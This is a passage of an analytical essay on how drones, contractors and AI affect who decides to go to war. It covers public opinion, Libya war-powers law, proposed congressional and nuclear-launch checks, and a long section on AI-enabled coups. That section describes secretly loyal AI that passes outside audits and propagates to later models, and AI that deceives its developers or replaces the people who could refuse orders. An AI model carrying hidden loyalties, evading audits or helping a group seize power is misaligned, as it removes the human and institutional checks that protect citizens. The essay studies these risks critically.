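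These experiments measure opinion before an attack. Most Americans supported the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq at first and turned against them only later. Drones might therefore matter less for winning support at the start of a war than for keeping it over several years in which few soldiers die. A survey about a single planned strike cannot measure that effect.

### Whether voters count foreign deaths

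Voters give some weight to harm on the other side. Johns and Davies ran four survey experiments in the United States and Britain, and support for military action was always lower when more foreign civilians died, though the effect was moderate. In a study by Walsh, which beSpacific summarises, the possibility of civilian deaths reduced support more than military casualties or mission failure did.

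Removing American soldiers from danger may even make voters pay more attention to foreign civilians. Walsh and Schulzke found that participants cared more about civilian deaths when no American troops were at risk. They also found that participants who were offered a peaceful alternative to a risky attack consistently wanted to try the alternative first, whether the attack would use drones or other weapons.

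In the arithmetic above, a public like this would count part of the other side's losses of 100. If it gave foreign losses a tenth of the weight of its own, the war with a gain of 50 and a cost of 40 would only break even. But the experimenters told people how many civilians had died or might die. A government can keep those figures secret, and Walsh and Schulzke note that the CIA and the US military's special-operations command disclose much less about their drone strikes than the Air Force does.

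### How leaders respond

Leaders seem to think voters are more sensitive to casualties than voters actually are. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler describe this belief as widespread among American policymakers. Even if it is wrong, it can restrain a president from sending troops, and it could make drones more tempting to him or her than surveys of voters suggest.

President Bill Clinton acted on this belief in NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo. American soldiers had died in Mogadishu, Somalia, in 1993, and he wanted to avoid a repetition. According to *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018), he chose to fight from the air to keep the risk to Americans low. US aircraft flew 23,208 missions in 78 days, and no American died in combat. About 500 Yugoslav civilians died. Drones only watched for targets, so most of the protection came from crewed aircraft and a weak opponent.

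President Obama, who had promised to reduce troop numbers in Iraq and Afghanistan, expanded drone strikes in Pakistan and elsewhere. *Beyond Humanity* (2020), from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues that operations with few or no troops on the ground helped the "war on terror" continue, because public debate was about how the United States fought and neglected whether it should be fighting at all. It is hard to know how much of this to attribute to drones, because without them Obama might have sent special forces or crewed aircraft, or left some of the targets alone.

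Leaders can also fight without public support. President George W. Bush continued the Iraq war after it became unpopular, and said that events would vindicate him. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones probably don't raise support enough to make the United States fight much more often. That is a fair reading of their surveys, but drones could have a larger effect on leaders who fear casualties, especially in small operations for which they would not risk soldiers. Some scholars welcome that possibility, because a government might then stop a massacre abroad that it would otherwise ignore.

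### When an adversary shoots down a machine

Using machines may also make a small clash less likely to escalate. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Two incidents prove little, so *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested the difference between losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft in seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience.

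Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response to the same fictional incident, in which a country called Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom died.

| Aircraft lost | Teams | Teams that proposed military strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | 4 | 0 |
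| Crewed aircraft | 3 | 3 |

The teams that had lost a drone preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer concluded. The teams that had lost a crew also worried about escalation, but thought the deaths required a forceful response.

Seven games is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever they had lost, there was a 1 in 35 chance that they would be exactly the three whose crew had died. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who on average chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Neither test included elected politicians, who would make the final decision and worry more about public opinion. But President Trump reasoned similarly about the drone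 that Iran shot down in 2019, saying, "We had nobody in the drone."

A milder response to each incident does not guarantee fewer wars, because drones can also make incidents more common. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article on Lin-Greenberg's later book, reports that states send drones into disputes more readily than they send people. In a separate wargame, he found that adversaries may also feel safer shooting drones down. Suppose a state makes 10 crewed flights a year near a rival's border, each with a 5 per cent chance of being shot down, and half of those losses lead to strikes. That gives an average of 0.25 rounds of strikes a year. If the state instead made 40 drone flights, each with a 10 per cent chance of being shot down, and only one loss in 20 led to strikes, the average would be 0.2, so the more frequent losses would cancel most of the benefit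 of restraint.

### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a 60-day limit on "hostilities" but does not define the term. The United States began bombing Libya on 19 March 2011, and President Obama reported to Congress two days later, so the 60 days ended on 20 May. By then he had neither obtained Congress's approval nor stopped the bombing. On 28 June Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Obama did not have to do either.

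Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, maintained that the operation was lawful and said his position was limited to its particular facts. The Daily Herald reported the four limits on which he relied:

- **The mission.** By then US forces were mainly supporting a NATO operation to protect civilians.
- **The exposure of American troops.** Few of them faced enemy fire, and no ground forces were fighting.
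- **The risk of escalation.** The administration did not expect the conflict to become much larger.
- **The military means.** The United States was using only part of the force available to it.

Drones helped to meet these conditions. *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* reports that they carried out 145 strikes, almost half of the American total. Drones continued striking after crewed aircraft had moved mostly into supporting roles, until the day Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, died. The chapter reports that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which had earlier advised that Obama could start the operation without Congress, objected to Koh's reading.

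Senator Richard Lugar found a weakness in the administration's argument that the Libya campaign did not involve "hostilities". A House committee had explained in 1973 that it replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the new term was somewhat broader. Koh (2011), in *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh*, acknowledged that American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya for the purposes of international law, yet the administration denied that the broader term applied. Koh had a partial answer, since a word can mean different things in international law and in an American statute. *An Overview of Harold Koh's Testimony on the WPR* (Chesney, 2011) records that he had called "hostilities" an "ambiguous term of art". Still, it is hard to see why Congress would have chosen a broader word if it meant to exclude months of bombing.

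The interpretation matters most when a legislature cannot agree. On 3 June the House rejected a resolution to withdraw from Libya, by 148 votes to 265, and on 24 June it refused to authorise the operation, by 123 to 295. The 60-day limit was meant for such a deadlock, but under Koh's interpretation it never applied, so the war could continue unless Congress overrode a veto to stop it.

The executive branch already considered danger to American troops when judging whether a president may start an operation alone. Koh also made it part of the test for how long an operation may last. Replacing soldiers with machines can therefore make it easier for a president to avoid Congress at both stages. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* suggests that robots able to attack without any troops abroad might eventually make the 1973 law obsolete.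 Koh did not go that far. A robotic attack on China, for example, would carry an obvious risk of escalation and would probably fail his test even if no American was near the fighting.

Private contractors can also make a war look smaller in official figures, because the military does not count their deaths among its casualties. The United States employed more than 260,000 contractors at the height of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Parliamentary rules that exempt small deployments, such as Ireland's and Switzerland's, leave a similar gap because they limit the number of soldiers but not the number of drones those soldiers control.

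### Costs that machines leave in place

An enemy that cannot reach the pilots can attack other targets. The United States fought the 2026 war on Iran largely from the air and sea, but the war still killed American service members and damaged American bases. People with no connection to the armed forces also paid more for fuel, and the war was not popular. However, the prospect of such consequences did not stop Trump from attacking, and they can prevent a war only if a leader expects them and cares about them.

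Weaker enemies have fewer ways to reach the American economy, but they can attack civilians. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's article predicts that extremist groups facing robots will turn to tourists, embassy staff, students and journalists as targets. It warns that a president could then cite those attacks as a reason to continue the war.

Machines also make defence cheaper. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where incoming rockets will land and fires only at those likely to hurt someone, which saves interceptors and gives an enemy less reason to fire. If a defender's machines reduced the attacker's expected gain from 50 to 35, below its losses of 40, the war would again be a bad choice. But a missile shield can also make it easier for a country to start a war by limiting the damage from retaliation, so its effect depends partly on which side owns it.

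Leaders deciding whether to go to war can avoid risking soldiers' lives more easily than they can avoid spending money. A Predator drone cost just over $4 million, compared with $17 million for a similarly capable crewed reconnaissance aircraft, but keeping Predators or Reapers on patrol for 24 hours could take up to 350 people, many of them contractors. Borrowing can still delay the cost to taxpayers, as it has over Iran, whereas a soldier's family learns of a death within days. AI could reduce the number of people needed to run such patrols, saving money but also leaving fewer people who could refuse an order.

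## Could a small group use AI to take the war power for itself?

A ruler who wants a war needs soldiers to fight it, officials to pass on the orders and technicians to keep the equipment working. Few of these people have a legal say in the decision, but if enough of them refuse together, they can stop the war. They also protect the laws that divide the war power, since a leader needs much the same people to shut down a parliament. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on advanced AI in place of human supporters. A group that carried one out could take the country to war without asking anyone else.

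### Why a coup needs people to go along with it

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a right-wing politician, Wolfgang Kapp, head of the German government. Most of the army neither joined them nor fought them. But unions called a general strike that stopped the trains and cut off water and electricity, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days.

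The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a military coup is mainly a problem of coordination. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, explains the idea in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers badly want to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to be on the winning side. Suppose an army has ten battalions, and all the commanders prefer the elected government, but each will obey whichever side he expects the others to back. They will arrest a plotter who controls one battalion if they expect one another to stay loyal, but they will accept him if they expect him to win, even though they prefer the government. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain, and each commander who stays silent adds to that impression.

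A small part of an army can take over a country in this way, but early and visible opposition can defeat it. The number of people a plan needs also matters. If an illegal plan needs 20 officers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or raising the alarm, the chance that none of them does is 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). If machines reduced the number of officers to three, that chance would rise to 73 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but a plan that needs fewer officers still leaves fewer people who could refuse or raise the alarm.

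### South Korea, December 2024

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television, and a military decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it. Yoon sent soldiers and police to the Assembly building. Some members climbed over fences to get in, staff blocked the doors with furniture, and a crowd gathered outside. At about one in the morning, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it a few hours later.

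The soldiers' hesitation gave the members time. An officer in the capital's defence command held up the special forces' helicopters for more than half an hour because he had not been told what they were for. Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag members out of the chamber, which he denied. Their troops did not drag anyone out. The vote needed 151 members, so keeping out 40 of the 190 would have prevented it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

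But the soldiers' hesitation alone would not have ended martial law. They still flew to the Assembly, broke windows and entered the building, and no unit openly changed sides. The delay helped because the constitution let Assembly members vote to lift martial law, and enough of them arrived to do so. Live broadcasts probably helped too. In Singh's terms, Yoon could not make his success look certain when any soldier with a phone could see that the leaders of both main parties opposed him. Machines that obeyed Yoon at once might have closed the chamber before the members got there.

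The case may also have involved force abroad. In November 2025, special prosecutors charged Yoon over military drone flights above Pyongyang in October 2024, alleging that he wanted to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. He denied it. If the charge is right, a president risked a war to gain power at home, using aircraft with no crew aboard who could object.

### Three ways to replace supporters with AI

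Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case that AI could remove this check, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three developments that would make a coup easier, and say all three depend on AI much more advanced than the systems that existed when they wrote in April 2025.

| Development | Who could use it | What the AI would have to do | Position in late 2026 |
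|---|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty: AI that openly obeys one leader | Heads of state, military commanders, heads of AI companies | Replace soldiers, officials or engineers | AI does some office and engineering work, but no army can replace its infantry with robots |
| Secret loyalty: AI that covertly serves someone other than its user | Heads and senior staff of AI companies, possibly officials or foreign spies | Pass every test while hiding its purpose, then act on it reliably | Researchers have built test models, but no case in a military system is publicly known |
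| Exclusive access: AI that only a few people may use | Heads of AI companies, senior officials | Surpass the best experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design | Developers restrict some models, but several companies compete at the frontier |

#### Openly loyal AI

Suppose that during a crisis an army buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state is also commander-in-chief, so he can plausibly insist that they obey him. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Forethought uses a scenario like this to show how a robot army could end up loyal to the head of state without anyone plotting it. Some officials might object, but a government that fears defeat has a reason to deploy the robots quickly and fix the rules later.

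Davidson said on the podcast AXRP that a robot army obeying only the president would defeat the US Constitution's purpose of limiting the president's control of the military. But he wasn't confident that the text forbids such an army, since it wasn't written with robots in mind. He also thinks a small minority of loyal robots could be enough. If 10 per cent obeyed the plotter and the other 90 per cent were programmed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, nobody would stop the 10 per cent. A rule that machines must stay out of politics therefore helps whoever moves first, as the German army's neutrality helped Kapp.

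Robots are still far from letting a small group take the war power for itself. Drones do much of the killing in Ukraine, but people launch, supply and repair them. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to less than $1, but that would help an army only if the robot could do the job.

AI could replace officials sooner. Governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff. If a leader needs 100 investigators to pursue 2,000 opponents, some of the investigators will probably refuse or talk to journalists. If software lets each investigator handle ten times as many cases, the leader needs only ten willing people. Much of that work is reading records and drafting documents, which language models can already do in part.

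#### Hidden loyalties

A company that sells AI to an army could make the AI secretly loyal to someone else. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the most likely culprit. He could replace engineers with AI that obeyed him, then have it make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would pass the loyalty on to later models, and eventually to the systems that design or control weapons. Today such a scheme would need many skilled employees, any of whom could expose it.

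*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could only test models with a hidden loyalty from the outside mostly failed to detect it, while checks of the training data were reliable. This is a good reason for an army to demand access to the data, but it is far from showing that a hidden loyalty could survive in a working military force.

In the AXRP interview, Davidson acknowledged several obstacles to secretly making military AI loyal to a small group. If anyone had kept a copy of the model, a new test might expose the plot five years later. An army would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and the plotters would have to build the loyalty into many of them even though military staff and contractors check the designs. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, added that a company head who could build AI that deceives everyone else should worry that it was deceiving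 him too. Davidson replied that the company might have tests its AI could not cheat, but agreed that this fear could slow a plot down. A president who openly demands loyal machines faces none of these obstacles, so a coup from a president's office seems the more immediate danger.

#### Exclusive access

Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the best AI. Fewer companies will be able to compete as costs rise, and once AI does most of the research, fewer people inside each company will need to use its strongest models. A company's head or a senior official could then have advice, hacking skills and weapons designs that nobody else could match.

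An early sign of restricted access came in 2026, when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies early access so they could repair their own systems. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant a private company chose who could prepare. Access was still far from exclusive, since many people inside and outside Anthropic could use the model.

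A person with sole access might hack an army's robots or have automated factories secretly build new ones. The factory plan requires the most of AI, which would have to invent weapons and run production almost without people. Davidson was unsure that exclusive access would be enough for a coup, and thought its most obvious use for a leader would be to get loyal AI into the government and the army. He had been surprised by how persuasive AI already was in 2025, but expected it to take longer to get good at political strategy. A model can learn quickly whether its code works, but a political plan may take years to succeed or fail.

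### Who could then start a war

A sudden coup is only one of the ways in which a few people could end up controlling war.

| Outcome | How it happens | Who could still prevent a war abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | A small group seizes power illegally | Other members of the group, until the leader can replace them |
| Step-by-step removal of checks | An elected leader weakens courts, legislature and civil service | The same bodies as before in law, but fewer of them in practice |
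| Gradual loss of influence | The state stops depending on its citizens' work | Voters, if elections still decide who governs |

After an ordinary coup, the new ruler still depends on the officers who helped, and they may refuse a war that threatens their own positions. A ruler with loyal machines could dismiss even those officers, and then nobody else could stop the ruler from going to war. Weeks's comparison of dictatorships gives reason to expect more disputes from such a ruler.

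Davidson gave AXRP a more specific reason to expect aggression, which is that a dictator could ignore domestic opposition. Power in the United States is divided among groups that value trade, democracy and particular allies, and many of them would oppose an attempt to dominate those allies. Davidson also agreed with Filan that people who stage coups are probably more inclined to use force than most. However, a ruler whom nobody can remove does not need to prolong a losing war to stay in office, though he also has less to fear from starting one.

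An elected leader can reach much the same position gradually. Venezuela was a democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers regarded it as authoritarian. Each step may look lawful, and the rules about war can formally stay in force, as they have in Russia. AI could make these steps easier by reducing the number of officials who have to cooperate. Blair's attorney general had doubts about the legality of invading Iraq, but a leader who relied on AI for legal opinions could keep changing the instructions until he got the answer he wanted.

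### When a state no longer needs its citizens' work

Citizens could also lose control of war without anyone trying to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work to function. About 60 per cent of US economic output pays for labour. If AI did most of that work, governments could tax the profits of AI companies and would have less reason to keep citizens content. The companies could also use their growing wealth to oppose laws that protect human jobs, which would weaken citizens further.

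Oil states are a partial precedent, since governments that live on oil revenue are often less accountable to their taxpayers. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A general strike against a war would threaten most of its revenue. If taxes on AI supplied 90% instead, the same strike would threaten only 10%.

A similar argument applies to soldiers. The historian James (2023) writes that both world wars led governments to extend the vote, because soldiers and their families expected something in return for their sacrifices. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that a government which needed a mass army had to face public debate and grief before it went to war, and that swarms of uncrewed weapons remove this constraint. But Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union raised enormous armies without giving their soldiers any real say, so a government's need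 for soldiers can help citizens bargain but does not guarantee that they get anything.

Voting could protect citizens even if their work were worth little. Pensioners do not work, yet politicians compete for their support. As long as elections are fair, voters can punish a leader for a war they dislike. The gradual loss would then matter mainly if a leader cancelled the elections, because citizens would have nothing to fall back on. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments could also use AI to influence what citizens believe, which would make voting a weaker protection.

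Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out conflict. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing may organise, strike or vote for parties that promise to restrict AI. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of ignoring effects that could slow or reverse the problem. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major upheaval before the technology arrives.

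Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that it becomes harder as economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another. The dispute is therefore largely about timing. Citizens can bargain with strikes and taxes while the economy still needs them, but may lose that leverage if they wait. Jedlička's objection makes it less likely that people would lose power without a struggle, but the conflict he expects could also be dangerous, because a leader might use unrest to justify emergency powers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that handing decisions to AI would make people permanently powerless only if it left them no realistic way of taking those decisions back.

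### How well the objections hold up

Machines need electricity, chips and repairs, so a modern Kapp would still depend on workers who could strike. Davidson argues that sufficiently advanced AI and robots could replace those workers too. These machines would have to run power stations, mines and chip factories, a much larger task than guarding a parliament. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a coup leader elsewhere would also depend on foreign suppliers.

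But a leader may not need full automation. Robots that kept working for a few weeks could outlast a strike, and people tend to return to work once a new government looks secure. So the need for workers and supplies protects better against a long war abroad, which uses up equipment, than against a quick seizure of power at home.

Competition between AI developers helps against some kinds of coup. If two companies are about equally advanced, each can check the other's models for hidden loyalties, and neither has exclusive access to the best AI. Davidson suggests that an army could let one company's system control a robot and give another company's system the power to shut it down. But competition does little against a president who openly demands that military AI be loyal to him, because the government decides which software its robots run. Foreign rivals are an even less attractive safeguard,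 since they might have to fight a war to undo the coup.

The spread of technology could also erase a plotter's lead. Rivals copy successful methods, and employees change jobs. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts also expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Forethought replies that a lead of a few months would matter far more if AI began to speed up its own development. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. Forethought's reply is sound if progress accelerates that much, but otherwise the spread of technology remains a good reason to doubt that anyone could keep the best AI to themselves.

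Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders. Under Anthropic's published principles, for example, its general-purpose Claude models should not help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. A robot soldier that reliably refused to close a parliament might be safer than a nervous conscript. But the law tends to be most disputed in the cases where refusal matters most. Yoon claimed that the constitution gave him the power to declare martial law, and a machine at the Assembly's doors would have had to decide whether he was right. Filan raised the opposite concern, that machines that always enforced existing law could prevent justified rebellions, such as the one that created the United States.

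AI that obeys the law would also do little to restrain a war ordered by a lawful leader. A machine that followed the Justice Department's reading of the law would have taken part in the attack on Venezuela. Such machines might refuse to help shut down Congress but still fight a war it hadn't approved, so refusal is a better safeguard against coups than against wars that one person chooses.

The argument's main weakness is that it assumes so much about future technology. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that many disaster scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated, and that evidence for one step in a scenario does not support the whole scenario. Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent and called the figure "very made up". He reached it partly by imagining two uncertain steps, each with a 40 per cent chance, which together would give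 16 per cent. He then wondered whether the risk should be higher because either a president or a company could try. He takes the risk seriously, but his estimate can't be used to compare this danger with others.

Even so, part of the argument holds without superhuman AI. A leader who replaces reluctant officials with software immediately has fewer people who can refuse orders, and could replace more of them as the software improves.

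### Whether fear of a rival concentrates power

People who fear that others will use AI to seize power may respond by gathering more power themselves. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop human-level AI before China does. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and they warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears. Such a programme would also put the most powerful AI under one organisation. Forethought warns that outside bodies might then know too little to check that organisation's models for hidden loyalties, and that the army and government would depend on a single supplier.

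The same thing could happen inside a country. A president who feared a coup by an AI company might take control of its models, and the company might become more secretive to avoid that. There is less evidence for this than for the race with China. On AXRP, Davidson said he did not think a president would stage a coup mainly to stop one by a company. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that governments notice when a supplier seems to have too much control.

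Centralising AI could reduce the risk if the people in charge had to answer to legislators, courts and outside auditors. Davidson thinks a carefully designed single project might be safer than leaving AI under the weak oversight that existed in 2025, though he would prefer several regulated developers. Governments that centralise out of fear may not take the time to design the project carefully.

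Fear of a rival's AI could also lead to war before any group had seized power. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can count missiles but cannot easily measure AI, so two governments could each believe they would win. A government that expected a rival to gain lasting dominance within months would have a reason to attack while it still could. Its leader could also argue for attacking without waiting for the legislature, and legislators would find it very hard to challenge secret estimates of the rival's AI.

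## Which rules could keep war decisions shared?

A rule can keep a war decision shared by adding someone whose agreement the leader needs, or by protecting people who can already refuse. Four questions help to judge any such rule: whose agreement it makes necessary, who enforces it, what it costs in speed or secrecy, and whether it is law, a pledge or only an idea. The main proposals for US war powers look like this:

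| Proposal | Whose agreement the president would need | Who would enforce it | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding ends after 20 days | Both houses of Congress, to continue | Pentagon finance officials, then the Justice Department | The enemy knows the date | Idea |
| Authorisations expire | Both houses, at each renewal | Congress, and courts if they are willing | The enemy knows the date | Congress set a limit for Lebanon in 1983, but no general rule exists |
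| Members of Congress can sue | A judge, if Congress has not approved the war | Courts | Secret evidence may come before a court | Idea |
| A second official for a nuclear first strike | One or two named officials | The officers who transmit launch orders | Minutes | Idea |

### Money that runs out

Ruhl proposes that Congress use its annual defence laws to end funding for any unauthorised operation 20 days after the president's first report on it, unless Congress votes to continue. Twenty days should be enough for real emergencies. Most of the truly defensive operations that presidents have reported since 1973, such as embassy evacuations and hostage rescues, lasted only a few days.

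The 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution is meant to take effect automatically, but presidents have used legal arguments to avoid it. A spending ban is harder to ignore because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. Officials who knowingly break that law risk criminal charges, so a Pentagon accountant would have a personal reason to refuse to make a banned payment. However, the Justice Department would have to bring those charges, and it answers to the president.

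A funding cut-off would also have to explicitly cover the use of existing weapons, because a ban on new money would not stop a president from firing missiles already paid for. Even then, officials may find money elsewhere. In 1982 Congress barred spending aimed at overthrowing Nicaragua's government. Members of President Reagan's staff later funded the rebels there through foreign donors and secret arms sales to Iran.

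Ruhl accepts that members of Congress are reluctant to cut off money for troops in the field, because voters may think Congress is abandoning the troops. He suggests that drone strikes would be easier to defund. Operations without soldiers are easier for a president to start, but if he is right, they would also be easier for Congress to stop. Congress could avoid seeming to abandon troops if, before any arrived, it passed a law denying money for offensive operations in a named region. It can also set an end date for operations already under way, as it did in 1994, when it barred spending on operations in or around Rwanda after 7 October except to protect US citizens.

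### Expiry dates, definitions and lawsuits

If the 2001 authorisation to use force against those responsible for the 11 September attacks had expired every two years, Congress would have had to renew it 12 times by now. A majority in either house could have ended it by declining to renew it, whereas repealing it takes a new law, which the president can veto. A 1957 authorisation lets a president use force in the Middle East against armed aggression by a country "controlled by international communism". Ruhl points out that a president could in theory use it to justify attacking Chinese forces there. But expiry dates would not restrain a president who claims to need no authorisation, as Trump did over Iran.

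Clearer definitions would limit such claims. Presidents have treated a series of strikes as separate incidents, each with its own 60-day limit, as Reagan did in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. The War Powers Resolution also covers only the "United States Armed Forces", so it does not apply to the CIA, which carried out a drone strike on a Venezuelan port facility in December 2025. In 1973 Senator Thomas Eagleton proposed covering anyone employed by the United States or acting under its direction, but his amendment failed. Ruhl proposes reviving it and adding cyberattacks that cause physical damage. A definition based on damage, rather than on where American personnel are, would also cover forces with few soldiers.

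Ruhl also wants Congress to give its members a right to sue over an unauthorised war and to set short deadlines for the courts. He suggests letting such cases start in the Supreme Court, but under *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Congress cannot add to the kinds of case that can start there. A fast appeal from a lower court would be more realistic. The Constitution also requires anyone who sues to have suffered a personal injury, and judges might still find that a member of Congress has not.

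All these changes would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, which is the same obstacle they are meant to overcome. Congress could make them easier to accept by delaying their start until after the next presidential election, since neither party would yet know whose president the changes would restrain.

### A second official for a nuclear first strike

In 2016 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to ban a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorised the strike. This would share the decision widely but give up any surprise. In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed a narrower check. Before a first strike, the defence secretary would certify that the order was genuine, and the attorney general would certify that it was lawful. A first strike would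 then need the agreement of both officials and the president, rather than the president alone.

The president appoints both officials and could dismiss either. Finding a willing replacement would take time and alert other people, so the check would still have some value. The president cannot dismiss the vice-president, who would therefore be a more independent choice.

Requiring a second official to agree to a first strike would cause little harmful delay, since a president planning one can usually wait a few minutes. But the president would keep sole authority to answer an attack. If a false alarm convinced the president that missiles were on their way, the launch would count as retaliation and no second official would have to agree.

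Unlike most limits on presidents, this one could be built into the equipment, so that the command centre could not send a valid launch order until the second official had entered a code. Congress would need some way to confirm that the armed forces had installed the lock and that nobody had built a way around it.

### Bills on AI and the use of force

The annual defence law of December 2024 states, as US policy, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but it sets no penalty. In 2023, Markey and three other senators had proposed a stronger rule that would have banned spending federal money to let an autonomous system launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, without meaningful human control. The ban would have applied even after an enemy had struck first.

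In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban in its draft of the defence authorisation bill for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

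For other weapons, the draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon already uses without defining it clearly. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. These rules would help operators stop an attack, but apart from the nuclear ban, they would do little about who decides to start a war.

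The Senate committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The House committee had already voted 44 to 12 for its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). Neither version was law by mid-November, because the two houses still had to agree on a final text and pass it. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) names the size of the defence budget and military action against Iran as the hardest disputes. If the bill fails, the AI rules may return soon. Jack Reed, a Democrat who co-wrote the text on which the Senate committee based them, is in line to chair that committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout*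 (2026).

The Pentagon's current policy on autonomous weapons is an internal directive, which it can change alone. Putting the rules in law would prevent that. The Cipher Brief reports in *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected it to change more often. The Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work under realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

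ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, proposes that a person spend at least five seconds considering each autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover urgent defence. Five seconds is very little time, since an operator working without a break could still approve 720 attacks in an hour. ARI's more promising proposal would require suppliers to document a system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before the Pentagon awarded a contract. ARI argues that design choices largely determine how much oversight is possible later, and that programmes gain political supporters once under way.

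### Can Congress bind the commander in chief?

If Congress banned AI nuclear launches, a president might argue that the ban was unconstitutional. Deeks and Waxman (2023), in *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?*, set out the two main arguments the executive branch could make.

A president could object to a law limiting how a weapon is used, arguing that this is a tactical decision, which belongs to the commander in chief. Congress could reply that it decides whether the United States has a weapon at all, so it can also attach conditions to its use. Deeks and Waxman found only one law that restricted a president's use of an existing weapon, a limit on anti-personnel mines, and Congress repealed it before it had any effect. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian commission, so Congress has controlled other aspects of the arsenal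 from the start. Deeks and Waxman think that claims of exclusive presidential power over tactics often go too far, although nobody knows exactly where Congress's power ends.

The executive's other argument is that the president may choose who carries out a military task, as government lawyers have long held. In 1860 the attorney general told President Buchanan that a president could decide which officer performed any duty. By that reasoning, a president might choose a machine. Defenders of a ban could answer that it protects the president's authority by keeping a machine from making the president's decision.

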